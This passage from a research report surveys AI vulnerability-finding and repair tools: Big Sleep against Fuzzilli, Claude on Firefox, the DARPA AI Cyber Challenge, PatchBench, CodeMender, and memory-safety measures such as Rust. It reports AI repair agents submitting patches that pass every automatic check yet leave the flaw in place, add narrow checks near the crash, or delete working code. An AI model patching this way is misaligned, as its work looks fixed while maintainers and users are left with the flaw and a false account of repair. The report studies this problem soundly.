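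Several old reports often describe symptoms of the same mistake, so AFuzz records each combination of a place in the code and a suspected flaw, and skips combinations it has already investigated. It also chooses old flaws that differ as much as possible, so that it covers many kinds of mistake before the money runs out.

In about a month on V8, AFuzz worked through roughly 750 of 3,146 old flaws and found 40 bugs, including three duplicates. Four of the 40 were vulnerabilities that earned a total of $35,000 in rewards. Using the same flaws, it found another 19 bugs, including one duplicate, in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari. Cost was the main limit, since Park and Yun's budget covered less than a quarter of the flaws they had collected. The method also needs past reports to learn from, which outsiders seldom have for closed-source software.

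It is less clear how much AFuzz's elaborate design contributed. AFuzz divides its work among four specialised agents, and in Park and Yun's trial on 100 old flaws this arrangement found nine bugs, the most of any they tried. But a single agent that decided how to divide the work did about as well. This fits Anthropic's experience that simple methods worked best on logic flaws. Park and Yun also warn that a design suited to one generation of models may not suit the next.

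### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on the same code

Groß's six-month comparison for Project Zero is unusually direct, because Google runs both the fuzzer and the agent routinely on V8. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, which Groß created, generates JavaScript programs and runs them continuously on many machines. It usually starts testing new code within a few hours. The agent, Big Sleep, runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test for any flaw it suspects. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, a system that sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's public bug tracker.

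It is hard for an agent to do well against fuzzers on V8, because developers have fuzzed this JavaScript engine for years and Fuzzilli is designed for such engines. The counts below cover April to September 2026.

| | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

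The lead between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli changes twice, depending on which reports are counted. Big Sleep filed more reports, but at first many of them concerned configuration mistakes that were real but had little effect on security, such as a mechanism that did not yet block unsafe settings properly. Fuzzilli is well ahead among reports that the tracker labels as vulnerabilities, but many of its reports duplicated earlier ones. In one case from May, ClusterFuzz failed to detect a duplicate because the program had crashed in a slightly different way. When a developer fixed the original flaw, the second report's test stopped failing, and ClusterFuzz closed that report the same day without anyone having worked on it.

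Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities for which developers had made at least one fix, and excluded duplicates and reports of intended behaviour. This left 37 of Fuzzilli's 178 reports, about a fifth, and 45 of Big Sleep's 95, almost half. Groß considers the totals roughly a tie.

The 25% overlap between Fuzzilli and Big Sleep comes from the bug tracker, and Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix a flaw soon after either tool reports it, which can remove it before the other tool would have found it.

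Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that the tools' findings could overlap by about 60%. This figure differs from the tracker's partly because the tracker records which flaws both tools actually reported in those six months, while the experiments estimated how many both could find. In either case, a substantial share of the flaws could be found by only one of the tools, and Groß recommends that software makers use both.

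Some of the difference probably comes from long-standing weaknesses of fuzzing. In a 2023 talk about Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith said that concurrency flaws remained hard to find by fuzzing. These flaws appear only when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another in a particular order, so a fuzzer can run the right input and still miss the flaw because the timing was slightly off.

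Groß gives no cost per flaw, which would matter to anyone choosing between the tools. Google's engineers have worked to make ClusterFuzz efficient but have not done the same for Big Sleep, and they have not tuned either system to find flaws as cheaply as possible. A cost comparison now would partly reflect how much work had gone into each system's efficiency.

### The Firefox results

In Anthropic's work on Firefox, a large program that many people have already tested, Ben Asher and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find published vulnerabilities in earlier versions of the browser. It found a high percentage of them, but the researchers could not tell how much it had worked out and how much it remembered from its training data. They therefore had it search the current version for unreported flaws.

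The model reported a use-after-free flaw in the JavaScript engine after twenty minutes. Three researchers checked the finding in turn before sending it to Mozilla, which develops Firefox. By then, the model had produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might not affect security.

Over two weeks, the project found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025. The researchers scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports, about one in five of which described a vulnerability. Mozilla's engineers said the reports were trustworthy because they included minimal tests that reproduced each problem, detailed demonstrations of the flaws and proposed patches.

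Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting the flaws than at finding them. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits, which worked only in a test setup without some of Firefox's usual protections. Mythos Preview's later results on Firefox show that newer models have narrowed that gap.

Most of the Firefox flaws that a model could find were still there after this search, which had looked very successful. On 21 April 2026, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with 271 fixes for flaws found using Mythos, the result of about two months' work by more than 100 developers. These figures come from *Myths in R2Land*, by the programmer pancake (2026), which links to Mozilla's own posts. Firefox 148, released two versions earlier, had contained most of the fixes from the first project. The jump from 22 to 271 does not measure the difference between the models, because Mythos is a stronger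 model and Mozilla's effort was also much larger.

### How AI-found flaws differ from others

Results from V8 and Firefox may not hold for other programs, since both are browser software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers a wider range, using public vulnerability records from January 2025 to August 2026. The number of new records more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

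*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that half of the vulnerabilities Google identified as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer from a distance. The share among other vulnerabilities was 26%. Google rated fewer of the AI-found flaws as low risk (39%, compared with 69%) and more as medium risk (58%, compared with 28%). That leaves about 3% of each set rated higher, so by Google's ratings the AI-found flaws were no more likely to be among the most dangerous.

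This doesn't necessarily mean agents are better at finding serious flaws. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google's researchers think the difference is largely due to where people use agents. Security teams tend to point them at infrastructure and at code that guards important privileges, where flaws are more likely to be serious. A fair comparison would need people and agents to search the same code, as in the V8 study.

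The records also leave out many AI-found flaws. CVE records have no standard label for them, so Google had to infer which flaws AI had found. Cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE identifier. If the missing flaws differ from the recorded ones, the percentages could be too high or too low.

Attackers have used at least some of these discoveries. An agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group exploited it within four days of the flaw's publication. Five more groups followed within a week. Google described such cases as an early indicator and not yet an established trend.

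VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, confirmed that 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws (1.3%) had been exploited, about the same as its rate for all vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. These data give little sign that attackers favour AI-found flaws, but with only 14 cases, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

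### Estimating how many flaws remain

A defender would most like to know what share of all the flaws these tools have found. The overlap between two tools seems to offer a way to estimate it. Ecologists use a similar method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many are marked. If the first catch contained *a* fish, the second contained *b*, and *m* of those had marks, the total is about

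*a* × *b* / *m*

In this case, Fuzzilli's 37 vulnerabilities are the first catch and Big Sleep's 45 are the second. If the 25% overlap means that a quarter of all the distinct flaws appeared in both lists, the tools shared about 16 flaws and found 66 between them. The estimated total is 37 × 45 / 16, or about 104, so 38 would remain unfound. With a 60% overlap, they would have shared 31 flaws and found 51 between them, for an estimated total of about 54 and only 3 unfound. The 60% figure comes from a different set of vulnerabilities, so the second calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how strongly the estimate depends on the overlap, which Project Zero could not determine precisely.

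The method also assumes that a marked fish is no easier to catch than any other. But some software flaws are easy for almost any tool to find, so two tools will share many of them, and the estimate will be too low. In the extreme case, V8 could contain another thousand flaws that neither tool can detect, and the 37, the 45 and the overlap would be the same. High agreement between two tools may therefore mean that they have found nearly everything, or only that they miss the same flaws.

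Combining very different tools reduces this problem but does not remove it. Fuzzilli and Big Sleep search in different ways, but both report through a system built to sort crashes, so both might miss a flaw that produces a wrong answer without causing a crash.

Researchers can also test a tool on flaws they already know about. An agent that finds 80 out of 100 known vulnerabilities would probably find a smaller share of those still hidden, because the ones people have already found are likely to be easier on average. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the known flaws, which is why Ben Asher and colleagues moved on to new ones.

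Code can still contain flaws after its maintainers have fixed everything an AI tool reported. Early in 2026, the programmer known as pancake, who maintains the free program-analysis toolkit radare2, had fixed everything that an OpenAI security tool reported. In the autumn, a scanner that Anthropic offers to open-source projects produced 372 more reports, each with a test that reproduced the problem. Pancake spotted no false alarms among them.

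Something similar happened with curl, which is among the most closely examined programs. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find no more flaws in it and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes how the security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on the code. AISLE sells that system and had a reason to publicise the result, but Stenberg confirmed the next day that the company had sent in 29 reports. Six of AISLE's findings received CVE records.

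## Systems that find and repair flaws on their own

When a scanner sends a maintainer 372 confirmed flaws, as happened with radare2, someone still has to repair them. AI systems can also do some of the repairs, which are partly easy to check because an input that crashed the old version should not crash the new one. But a repaired program can pass that check and still contain the flaw, or no longer work properly.

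### The repair loop

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied seven automatic repair systems and found that all of them work in much the same way. For the image library with the unchecked caption length, the steps would be:

1. The system compiles the library with a sanitizer and opens a photograph whose caption is too long. The sanitizer's report gives the line that failed and the chain of function calls that led there.
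2. An agent looks for the cause. In this example it is a missing check just before the copying line, but the mistake can be in a different file from the crash.
3. The agent writes a patch that rejects captions longer than 64 bytes.
4. The system rebuilds the library.
5. It opens the same photograph again and runs the project's own tests. If the build fails, the library crashes or a test fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again.
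6. The system compares the patch with its earlier ones, since one patch may fix dozens of crashing files, and submits it if it adds something.

The systems differed mainly in how they organised the agents. Team Atlanta's had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one of them produced a patch that passed the checks. Another team's system, Shellphish's, collected several candidate patches and ranked them. Three of the seven systems could also write a patch without a failing input. This helps with flaws that are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger, though the system then lacks its most direct test, which is to rerun the failing input on the patched program.

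### The AI Cyber Challenge

All seven systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. A semifinal in 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

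The organisers used 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, ranging from libexif, with 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. They planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on past flaws, so that a language model could not recall the published repair. In some tasks the system had to search a whole project. In others it received a set of recent changes and had to find a flaw that appeared only with those changes. Eight tasks contained no planted flaws, so the systems could find only real ones.

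A correct patch earned up to six points and a failing input up to two, and both lost value as the deadline approached. Teams could also earn points for judging whether other tools' reports were valid and for linking each patch to the right failing input. A patch counted only if it stopped every failing input that any team or the organisers had for that flaw. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the patching part of Team Atlanta's system, the organisers also checked patches by hand after the contest.

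The organisers then multiplied each task's score by

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>

where *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy this is 0.9999, so the team loses almost nothing. At 50% it is 0.9375, a loss of about 6%, and at 40% the loss is 13%. The rule was therefore quite lenient. A maintainer who received one bad patch for every good one would probably have been less forgiving.

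The systems in the final together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%, and a patch took two hours.

### Why the published figures differ

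*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides for the awards ceremony, put the number of planted flaws at 70, which made the success rates 77% for finding and 61% for patching. The competition's administrator later reviewed the count and reduced it to 63. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the rates rose to 86% and 68%. The 68% is the share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's announcement in one place describes it as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched. They patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

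DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is lower than the cost of finding and repairing a flaw. Carney defines a successful task as a failing input, a patch, a judgement on another tool's report or a correctly linked set of these, so a single flaw could account for several successes. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws they patched. That overstates the cost for a single system, because several teams often repaired the same flaw. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 and submitted 31 accurate patches, or roughly $3,300 per patch, including the cost of searching for flaws.

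The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18 of these, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. The counts most likely differ because DARPA was still reporting the flaws to maintainers when it published its figure, while Zhang and colleagues worked from the full competition database. Many of the 25 flaws allowed certain inputs to make a program run out of memory, which can stop a service but would not normally let an attacker take it over.

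### What the systems found that fuzzing missed

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same projects to see how much the competing systems added to older methods. They used only the harnesses through which a planted flaw was reachable, gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and ran the test three times. They counted a flaw as findable if any run triggered it. The choice of harnesses favoured the fuzzers, since the competing systems did not know in advance which harnesses led to flaws.

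The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They did worse on Java partly because the programs often needed carefully structured input, such as a valid XML document, and the starting inputs were worse. Many of the Java flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The organisers had also made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test whether the systems could patch them and tell similar crashes apart.

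The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system received a list of recent changes, which narrowed the search. Some flaws could be triggered only by a valid PDF or spreadsheet, and others only by an input that still worked after the program had decompressed or decoded it. Language models probably account for most of these discoveries. One team, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, added only language models to ordinary parallel fuzzing and still found several flaws that the fuzzers could not.

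Neither the fuzzers nor any of the seven systems triggered two of the flaws in curl. Triggering them meant working through encryption and similar calculations by hand, and the models kept making mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving models tools to check this kind of work.

Systems also missed flaws that plain fuzzing could find, mostly for mundane reasons. Wireshark has 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, and building them all used up some systems' disk space or memory. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once threw away inputs that would have triggered it.

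### How reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize by a wide margin. The table gives each team's score and the accuracy of its patches.

| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% |
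| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% |

The scores are a poorer measure of technical skill than they seem. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third and Theori's after the fourth. Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 failing inputs for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug was second best at finding flaws but lost most of its patching points because of a bug in the part that submitted patches. Team Atlanta's system ran to the end and collected points for flaws that its rivals could probably have handled.

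Accuracy settled second place. Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits if its inaccurate submissions had not cost it 16.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the contest's top three if it had applied them reliably. This probably matters to companies that want to run such a system on their own code for months, although the contest was an unusually harsh test because nobody was allowed to restart a failed system.

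### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

The more serious problem was the quality of the patches. Zhang and colleagues studied it under controlled conditions by testing two simple patching agents on all 63 planted flaws. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and MultiRetrieval, one of the eight agents in Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received an input that triggered each flaw, so they did not have to find it.

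For 53 flaws, Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check, meaning that the program compiled, the failing input no longer crashed it and the project's tests succeeded. Two people then reviewed the patches independently and found that they were wrong for 20 of the 53 flaws (38%). MultiRetrieval's were wrong for 26 of 57 (46%). The review took two person-weeks, much longer than the agents had needed to write the patches.

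Some patches left the underlying flaw in place. In PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files, planted flaws caused an endless loop. The agents commonly capped the number of times the loop could run, which stopped the program from hanging, but a long, valid document might now hit the cap.

Other patches were incomplete. Another planted flaw in PDFBox let a hostile document make the library's XML parser fetch outside files. One patch for it tightened the parser's settings but omitted one that was essential for security.

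A patch can also remove a flaw but damage the program. In libavif, an image library, one patch stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The program calculates each pixel's colour partly from neighbouring pixels, which the patch mishandled. The project's tests all passed because they did not cover this.

The finalists' more complex systems correctly patched 16 flaws that neither simple agent could patch, but they also submitted wrong patches. Their accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%, although the extremes are misleading. Shellphish scored 100% on only 11 patches. The low figures for Theori and Fuzzing Brain came mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks, probably because their systems generated many patches at once without removing duplicates properly. Under the rules, a working patch could also count as inaccurate if other patches already covered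 the same flaws.

The more accurate systems tested each patch against several failing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program briefly or had a language model criticise failed attempts. Shellphish's system, for example, fuzzed every patched program for five minutes. With only seven systems to compare, it is hard to know how much each check contributed. Theori's system tested its patches against all the failing inputs it had, but most of its submissions were still inaccurate. The three teams with the lowest accuracy were also the three whose systems sometimes submitted patches without any failing input to test them on. That fits the idea that testing against a failing input matters, but the teams limited how many of these patches they submitted, so there were probably too few to explain the whole difference in accuracy.

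### Newer models, stricter tests

The models used in the contest are now old, and newer ones are much better at stopping a crash. But *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong patches are still common. It started from an existing benchmark of 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs, on which OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the reported crash 97.3% of the time. That figure overstates how well the agent repaired the flaws, for two reasons.

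Across three agents, about a quarter of the patches were nearly identical to the ones the developers had originally published, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. The agents also tended to patch the place where the program crashed, even when the mistake was elsewhere.

An agent can stop a crash without fixing the flaw that caused it, as happened with mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list for the part of mruby that runs the compiled program. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, some calls with 15 arguments went through unpacked. mruby then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have touched. The developers corrected the number, but the agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was a list.

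The patch stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation elsewhere could still read the wrong memory. The patch also failed silently if the first of the 15 arguments was itself a list. The check then passed, and the program treated that list as the full set of arguments and continued with the wrong data.

For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues chose 213 flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They also tested the patches more strictly, using a fuzzer to produce both harmless inputs and further inputs that triggered the same flaw. The patched program had to survive all the inputs that triggered the flaw, and give the same output on the harmless ones as a version the researchers had repaired by hand. It also had to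 pass the project's tests.

| System | Stopped the original crash | Stopped related crashes too | Also kept the program's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Team Atlanta's system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Trail of Bits' system | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
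| Theori's system | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Codex's patches stopped the original crash for 207 flaws, but 81 of them (39%) failed a stricter test. About half of the 81 added narrow checks near the crash that other inputs could get around. Some agents removed the code that crashed. In the network tool nDPI, Trail of Bits' system prevented a memory error by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections.

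PatchBench leaves out the easier flaws, whose cause is where the program crashes, and its tests are stricter. Agents may therefore have improved even though the 39% is close to the 38% that Zhang and colleagues found for Claude Code with a 2025 model. For the same reason, agents should do better than 59% on a typical set of flaws. But even the stricter tests let some bad patches through. The PatchBench researchers reviewed the Codex patches that passed every test and found that 7.1% left part of the cause in place.

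Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 systems tested failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks.

The three contest winners did worse than the general-purpose agents, although they ran the same new models. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to designs that compensated for older models' weaknesses but now limit newer ones. For instance, one of Team Atlanta's agents can change only a single function in each patch, and Theori's system lets the model give up when its confidence is low. Park and Yun's warning about tying a design to one generation of models seems to apply to repair as well.

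Developers cannot use the strictest of these tests directly, because it requires a correct repair that somebody has already written. They can instead run the patched and flawed programs on the same harmless inputs and compare the outputs. This would reveal the wrong colours in libavif, but it would also flag correct patches that are meant to change the program's output.

### Repair systems in use

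After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software, with a limit of $10,000 per project for each team. When this round ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The teams had to adapt their systems for this work, for example because maintainers need reports that a person can read, while the contest needed only data for a scoring program. The total of 83 is for vulnerabilities found and does not show how many patches were correct.

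Google's repair agent, CodeMender, works on the same principle as the contest systems. Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that open-source projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's security fixes in six months, according to The Hacker News (2025). Some of those projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. CodeMender uses a language model to compare the old and new code and catch patches that change a program's behaviour, then revises any patch the model flags. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its researchers also reviewed every patch before sending it out.

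In July 2026 Google began offering CodeMender to other companies as a preview service that drafts fixes for their developers to review, according to Tarre's *Google launches CodeMender to scan & fix vulnerabilities* (2026). CodeMender also writes the patches that Google attaches to OSS-Fuzz reports. It receives the details of each crash, explores several possible causes at once, and checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. It sends nothing to projects that refuse AI-written code. Google's engineers also review each patch, though Kilian and Ingram describe this as a temporary measure for the trial period. Results from the contest and PatchBench suggest that Google should be slow to drop this review, since patches can pass all three automatic checks and still be wrong. The Chrome team also uses Google's Gemini models to find, sort and patch flaws in the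 browser, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

OpenAI's equivalent is Codex Security, first tested as Aardvark. It first describes what a program does, what it trusts and where an attacker might get in, and developers can correct this description. It then searches for flaws, tries to confirm them in an isolated copy of the program and proposes patches. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the tool scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and identified 792 critical flaws and 10,561 of high severity, and that false alarms fell by more than half during testing. These figures measure how well it finds flaws, and the announcement does not give the share of its patches that were correct. That share cannot be calculated for CodeMender's 72 fixes either, because Google did not publish how many patches it had discarded or how many the projects had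 turned down.

People still do much of the work of repairing serious flaws. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, while OpenAI and several security companies helped with research and prepared protections before the flaw became public.

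## Stricter compilers, linters and safer languages

A repair system can only fix flaws that somebody has found. Google has about a billion lines of C++. Google (2025) concluded that fuzzing and sanitizers had shown how large its memory-safety problem was but could not noticeably reduce it in a codebase of that size. The company therefore also changes its compilers, libraries and programming languages so that a mistake does less harm even if nobody notices it.

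### One overrun and five defences

Suppose the image library copies a 70-byte caption into its 64-byte space, so that six bytes spill into the memory next to it.

A linter checks source code for suspicious patterns without running it. It might warn that the number of bytes to copy comes from the file and that no line compares this number with 64. The programmer can ignore the warning, and the library will still compile.

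A strict compiler will not build the library until the programmer changes the code. Because the length of future captions is unknown at compile time, the compiler bans a risky way of writing code instead of the particular mistake. It might reject every copy to a bare memory address and accept only data types that record their own length. Such a rule also rejects many harmless lines, which someone must then rewrite.

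With a run-time bounds check, the compiler adds a comparison just before the copy. Since 70 is greater than 64, the program stops before it overwrites anything.

Rust builds such checks into the language. Each block of memory carries its length, and ordinary Rust code cannot write past the end. The programmer can reject the file with the long caption, and if they forget, the program stops. Rust's compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory, so it can reject use-after-free mistakes, which bounds checks do not address. The exception is code marked "unsafe", which can use bare memory addresses. Programmers need some unsafe code to control hardware or call C libraries.

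Memory tagging is a check made by the processor. Each block of memory gets a small number, its tag, and the program's address for the block carries the same number. Suppose a library copies a caption that is six bytes too long for the space reserved for it. If the caption's block has tag 5 and the next block has tag 9, the processor detects the mismatch when the copy reaches the next block, and the operating system ends the program. But if the library keeps the caption and the name of the file's owner in the same block, the six extra bytes can change the owner's name without causing a mismatch.

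The last three defences often turn a possible break-in into a crash. A crash is usually less harmful, but an attacker who can crash a photo website with one upload can keep it offline. Crashes can also do harm when nobody is attacking. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) traces a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, to Rust code that stopped when an expected value was missing.

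### Sorting a linter's warnings with language models

Linters have long raised false alarms. A linter that examines one function at a time will warn about the copying line even if another function in the image library already rejects long captions. A more thorough linter can follow the data between functions, but by Rice's theorem it cannot be right about every program, so it will miss some flaws or report some that do not exist.

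*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) measured how much time false warnings take up at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. The researchers collected 433 warnings of three common types from the company's advertising software, and 328 of them, about three in four, were false. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check each warning, so checking the false ones alone would take 55 to 109 hours.

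The researchers then tried several ways of using language models to dismiss false warnings. Methods that combined a model with conventional analysis eliminated 94% to 98% of them while keeping a high share of the real warnings. That would leave developers with only about 7 to 20 false warnings to read. The analysis can gather the code that leads to the suspicious line, and the model can judge whether an earlier check already prevents the flaw.

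Dismissing a real warning does more harm than keeping a false one, however. A false warning wastes up to 20 minutes, but if the model dismisses a real one, the flaw may stay in the program for years. A method that kept 95% of the 105 real warnings would still discard about five. The study also measured misses only among the warnings that Tencent's tool raised, so it does not show how many flaws the tool overlooked.

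Models are worse at finding flaws when they can only read the code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early attempts to use models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to inspect risky parts of Firefox. The models raised too many false alarms for Mozilla to use them widely. The results became useful once agents could test whether a suspected flaw was real, but many linter warnings have no simple test.

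A company can also avoid having to decide which warnings are real by making the compiler reject all code that could contain a certain mistake. Google's *Safer C at Scale with Static Analysis* (2025) sums up this approach as "rule out bug classes, don't chase bugs". This shifts the work to programmers, who must rewrite code until the compiler accepts it.

### Bounds checks in Google's C++ code

The C++ standard library includes data structures such as lists that store their own length. For decades, the usual way of reading an item from such a list did not check whether the item existed. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company turned on such checks, first in Chrome in 2022 and later across the servers behind Search, Gmail, Maps and other services.

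On average, the checks slowed Google's services by 0.30%. A company with 1,000 fully loaded servers would need about three more. The slowdown is small partly because the compiler removes checks that it can show are unnecessary. For example, if a loop runs from the first item of a list to the last, the program doesn't need a check at each step. Google's engineers also found a needless check in the library, and removing it cut the average slowdown from 0.35% to 0.30%.

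The rollout took much more effort than changing a setting, because code that had seemed to work would now stop running whenever it broke a rule. Google turned the checks on in its tests more than a year before publishing its results, and fixed hundreds of bugs. It then gave developers time to adapt, and deployed the checks across its servers over several months.

The checks have exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some over ten years old, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Crashes from forbidden memory accesses fell by 30%. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own security staff played the attackers. These are good results for reliability, but Google did not report how many of the bugs an attacker could have exploited.

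A few components still run without the checks, and developers deliberately leave them out of some code that must be very fast. The checks also cover only the library's own data structures, so they don't protect a bare block of memory like the one in the image library, and they don't address use-after-free flaws. Google found that overruns and similar errors accounted for 40% of the memory-safety exploits that attackers were known to have used between 2014 and 2023.

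Other developers can now get the same protection more easily. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes the work with Apple that made the checks fit for released programs as well as for testing. Xcode 16, Apple's software for building apps, offers the checks as a setting, according to BSSw, a website for scientific programmers. C++26, the new version of the language, includes a hardened standard library that checks dozens of common operations, as Sutter explains in *Poll*. Simply recompiling code as C++26 also removes a class of flaws in which a program reads a variable before giving it a value.

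Plain C is harder to protect because a C function often receives the address of a block of memory without its length. Apple's bounds-safety extension for C lets programmers state the length. In the image library, they would annotate the caption's address as pointing to 64 bytes. The compiler adds a check wherever the program uses that address, unless it can show that the access is safe. It also rejects code that could make the stated length wrong. Programmers can adopt the extension one file at a time, which suits old code, but they have to go through that code and add the annotations.

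### Android's move to Rust

Google has gone further with Android, where it writes much of the new low-level code in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, whereas they usually make up around 70% in large C and C++ programs. In the first three quarters of that year, Google's developers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting deleted lines.

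Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but if flaws turn up at random, finding one is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.1 per million lines, which would still be roughly 900 times lower than for C and C++.

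A more serious objection is that both numbers include only the flaws people have found. The C and C++ figure reflects many years of searching, while most of the Rust code is new. AI agents may find more flaws in the Rust code, though they would have to find about 5,000 to match the rate for C and C++.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as C code, they would contain about 200. The number found is much lower, and Vander Stoep suggests several reasons. Most of Rust's checks still apply in unsafe blocks, programmers usually wrap the blocks in small functions that are easy to reason about, and reviewers look at them more carefully.

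The one flaw was an overrun in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images, and Google fixed it before any public release. It would probably have been harmless on most phones. Android's default memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, places an inaccessible region next to large blocks of memory, so the overrun caused a crash instead of silently changing other data. Google is still working to make this allocator mandatory for all phone makers.

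Rust also saved Google's developers some work. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams choose which parts of Android to write in Rust, so these comparisons are not a controlled experiment, but many of the same engineers work in both languages.

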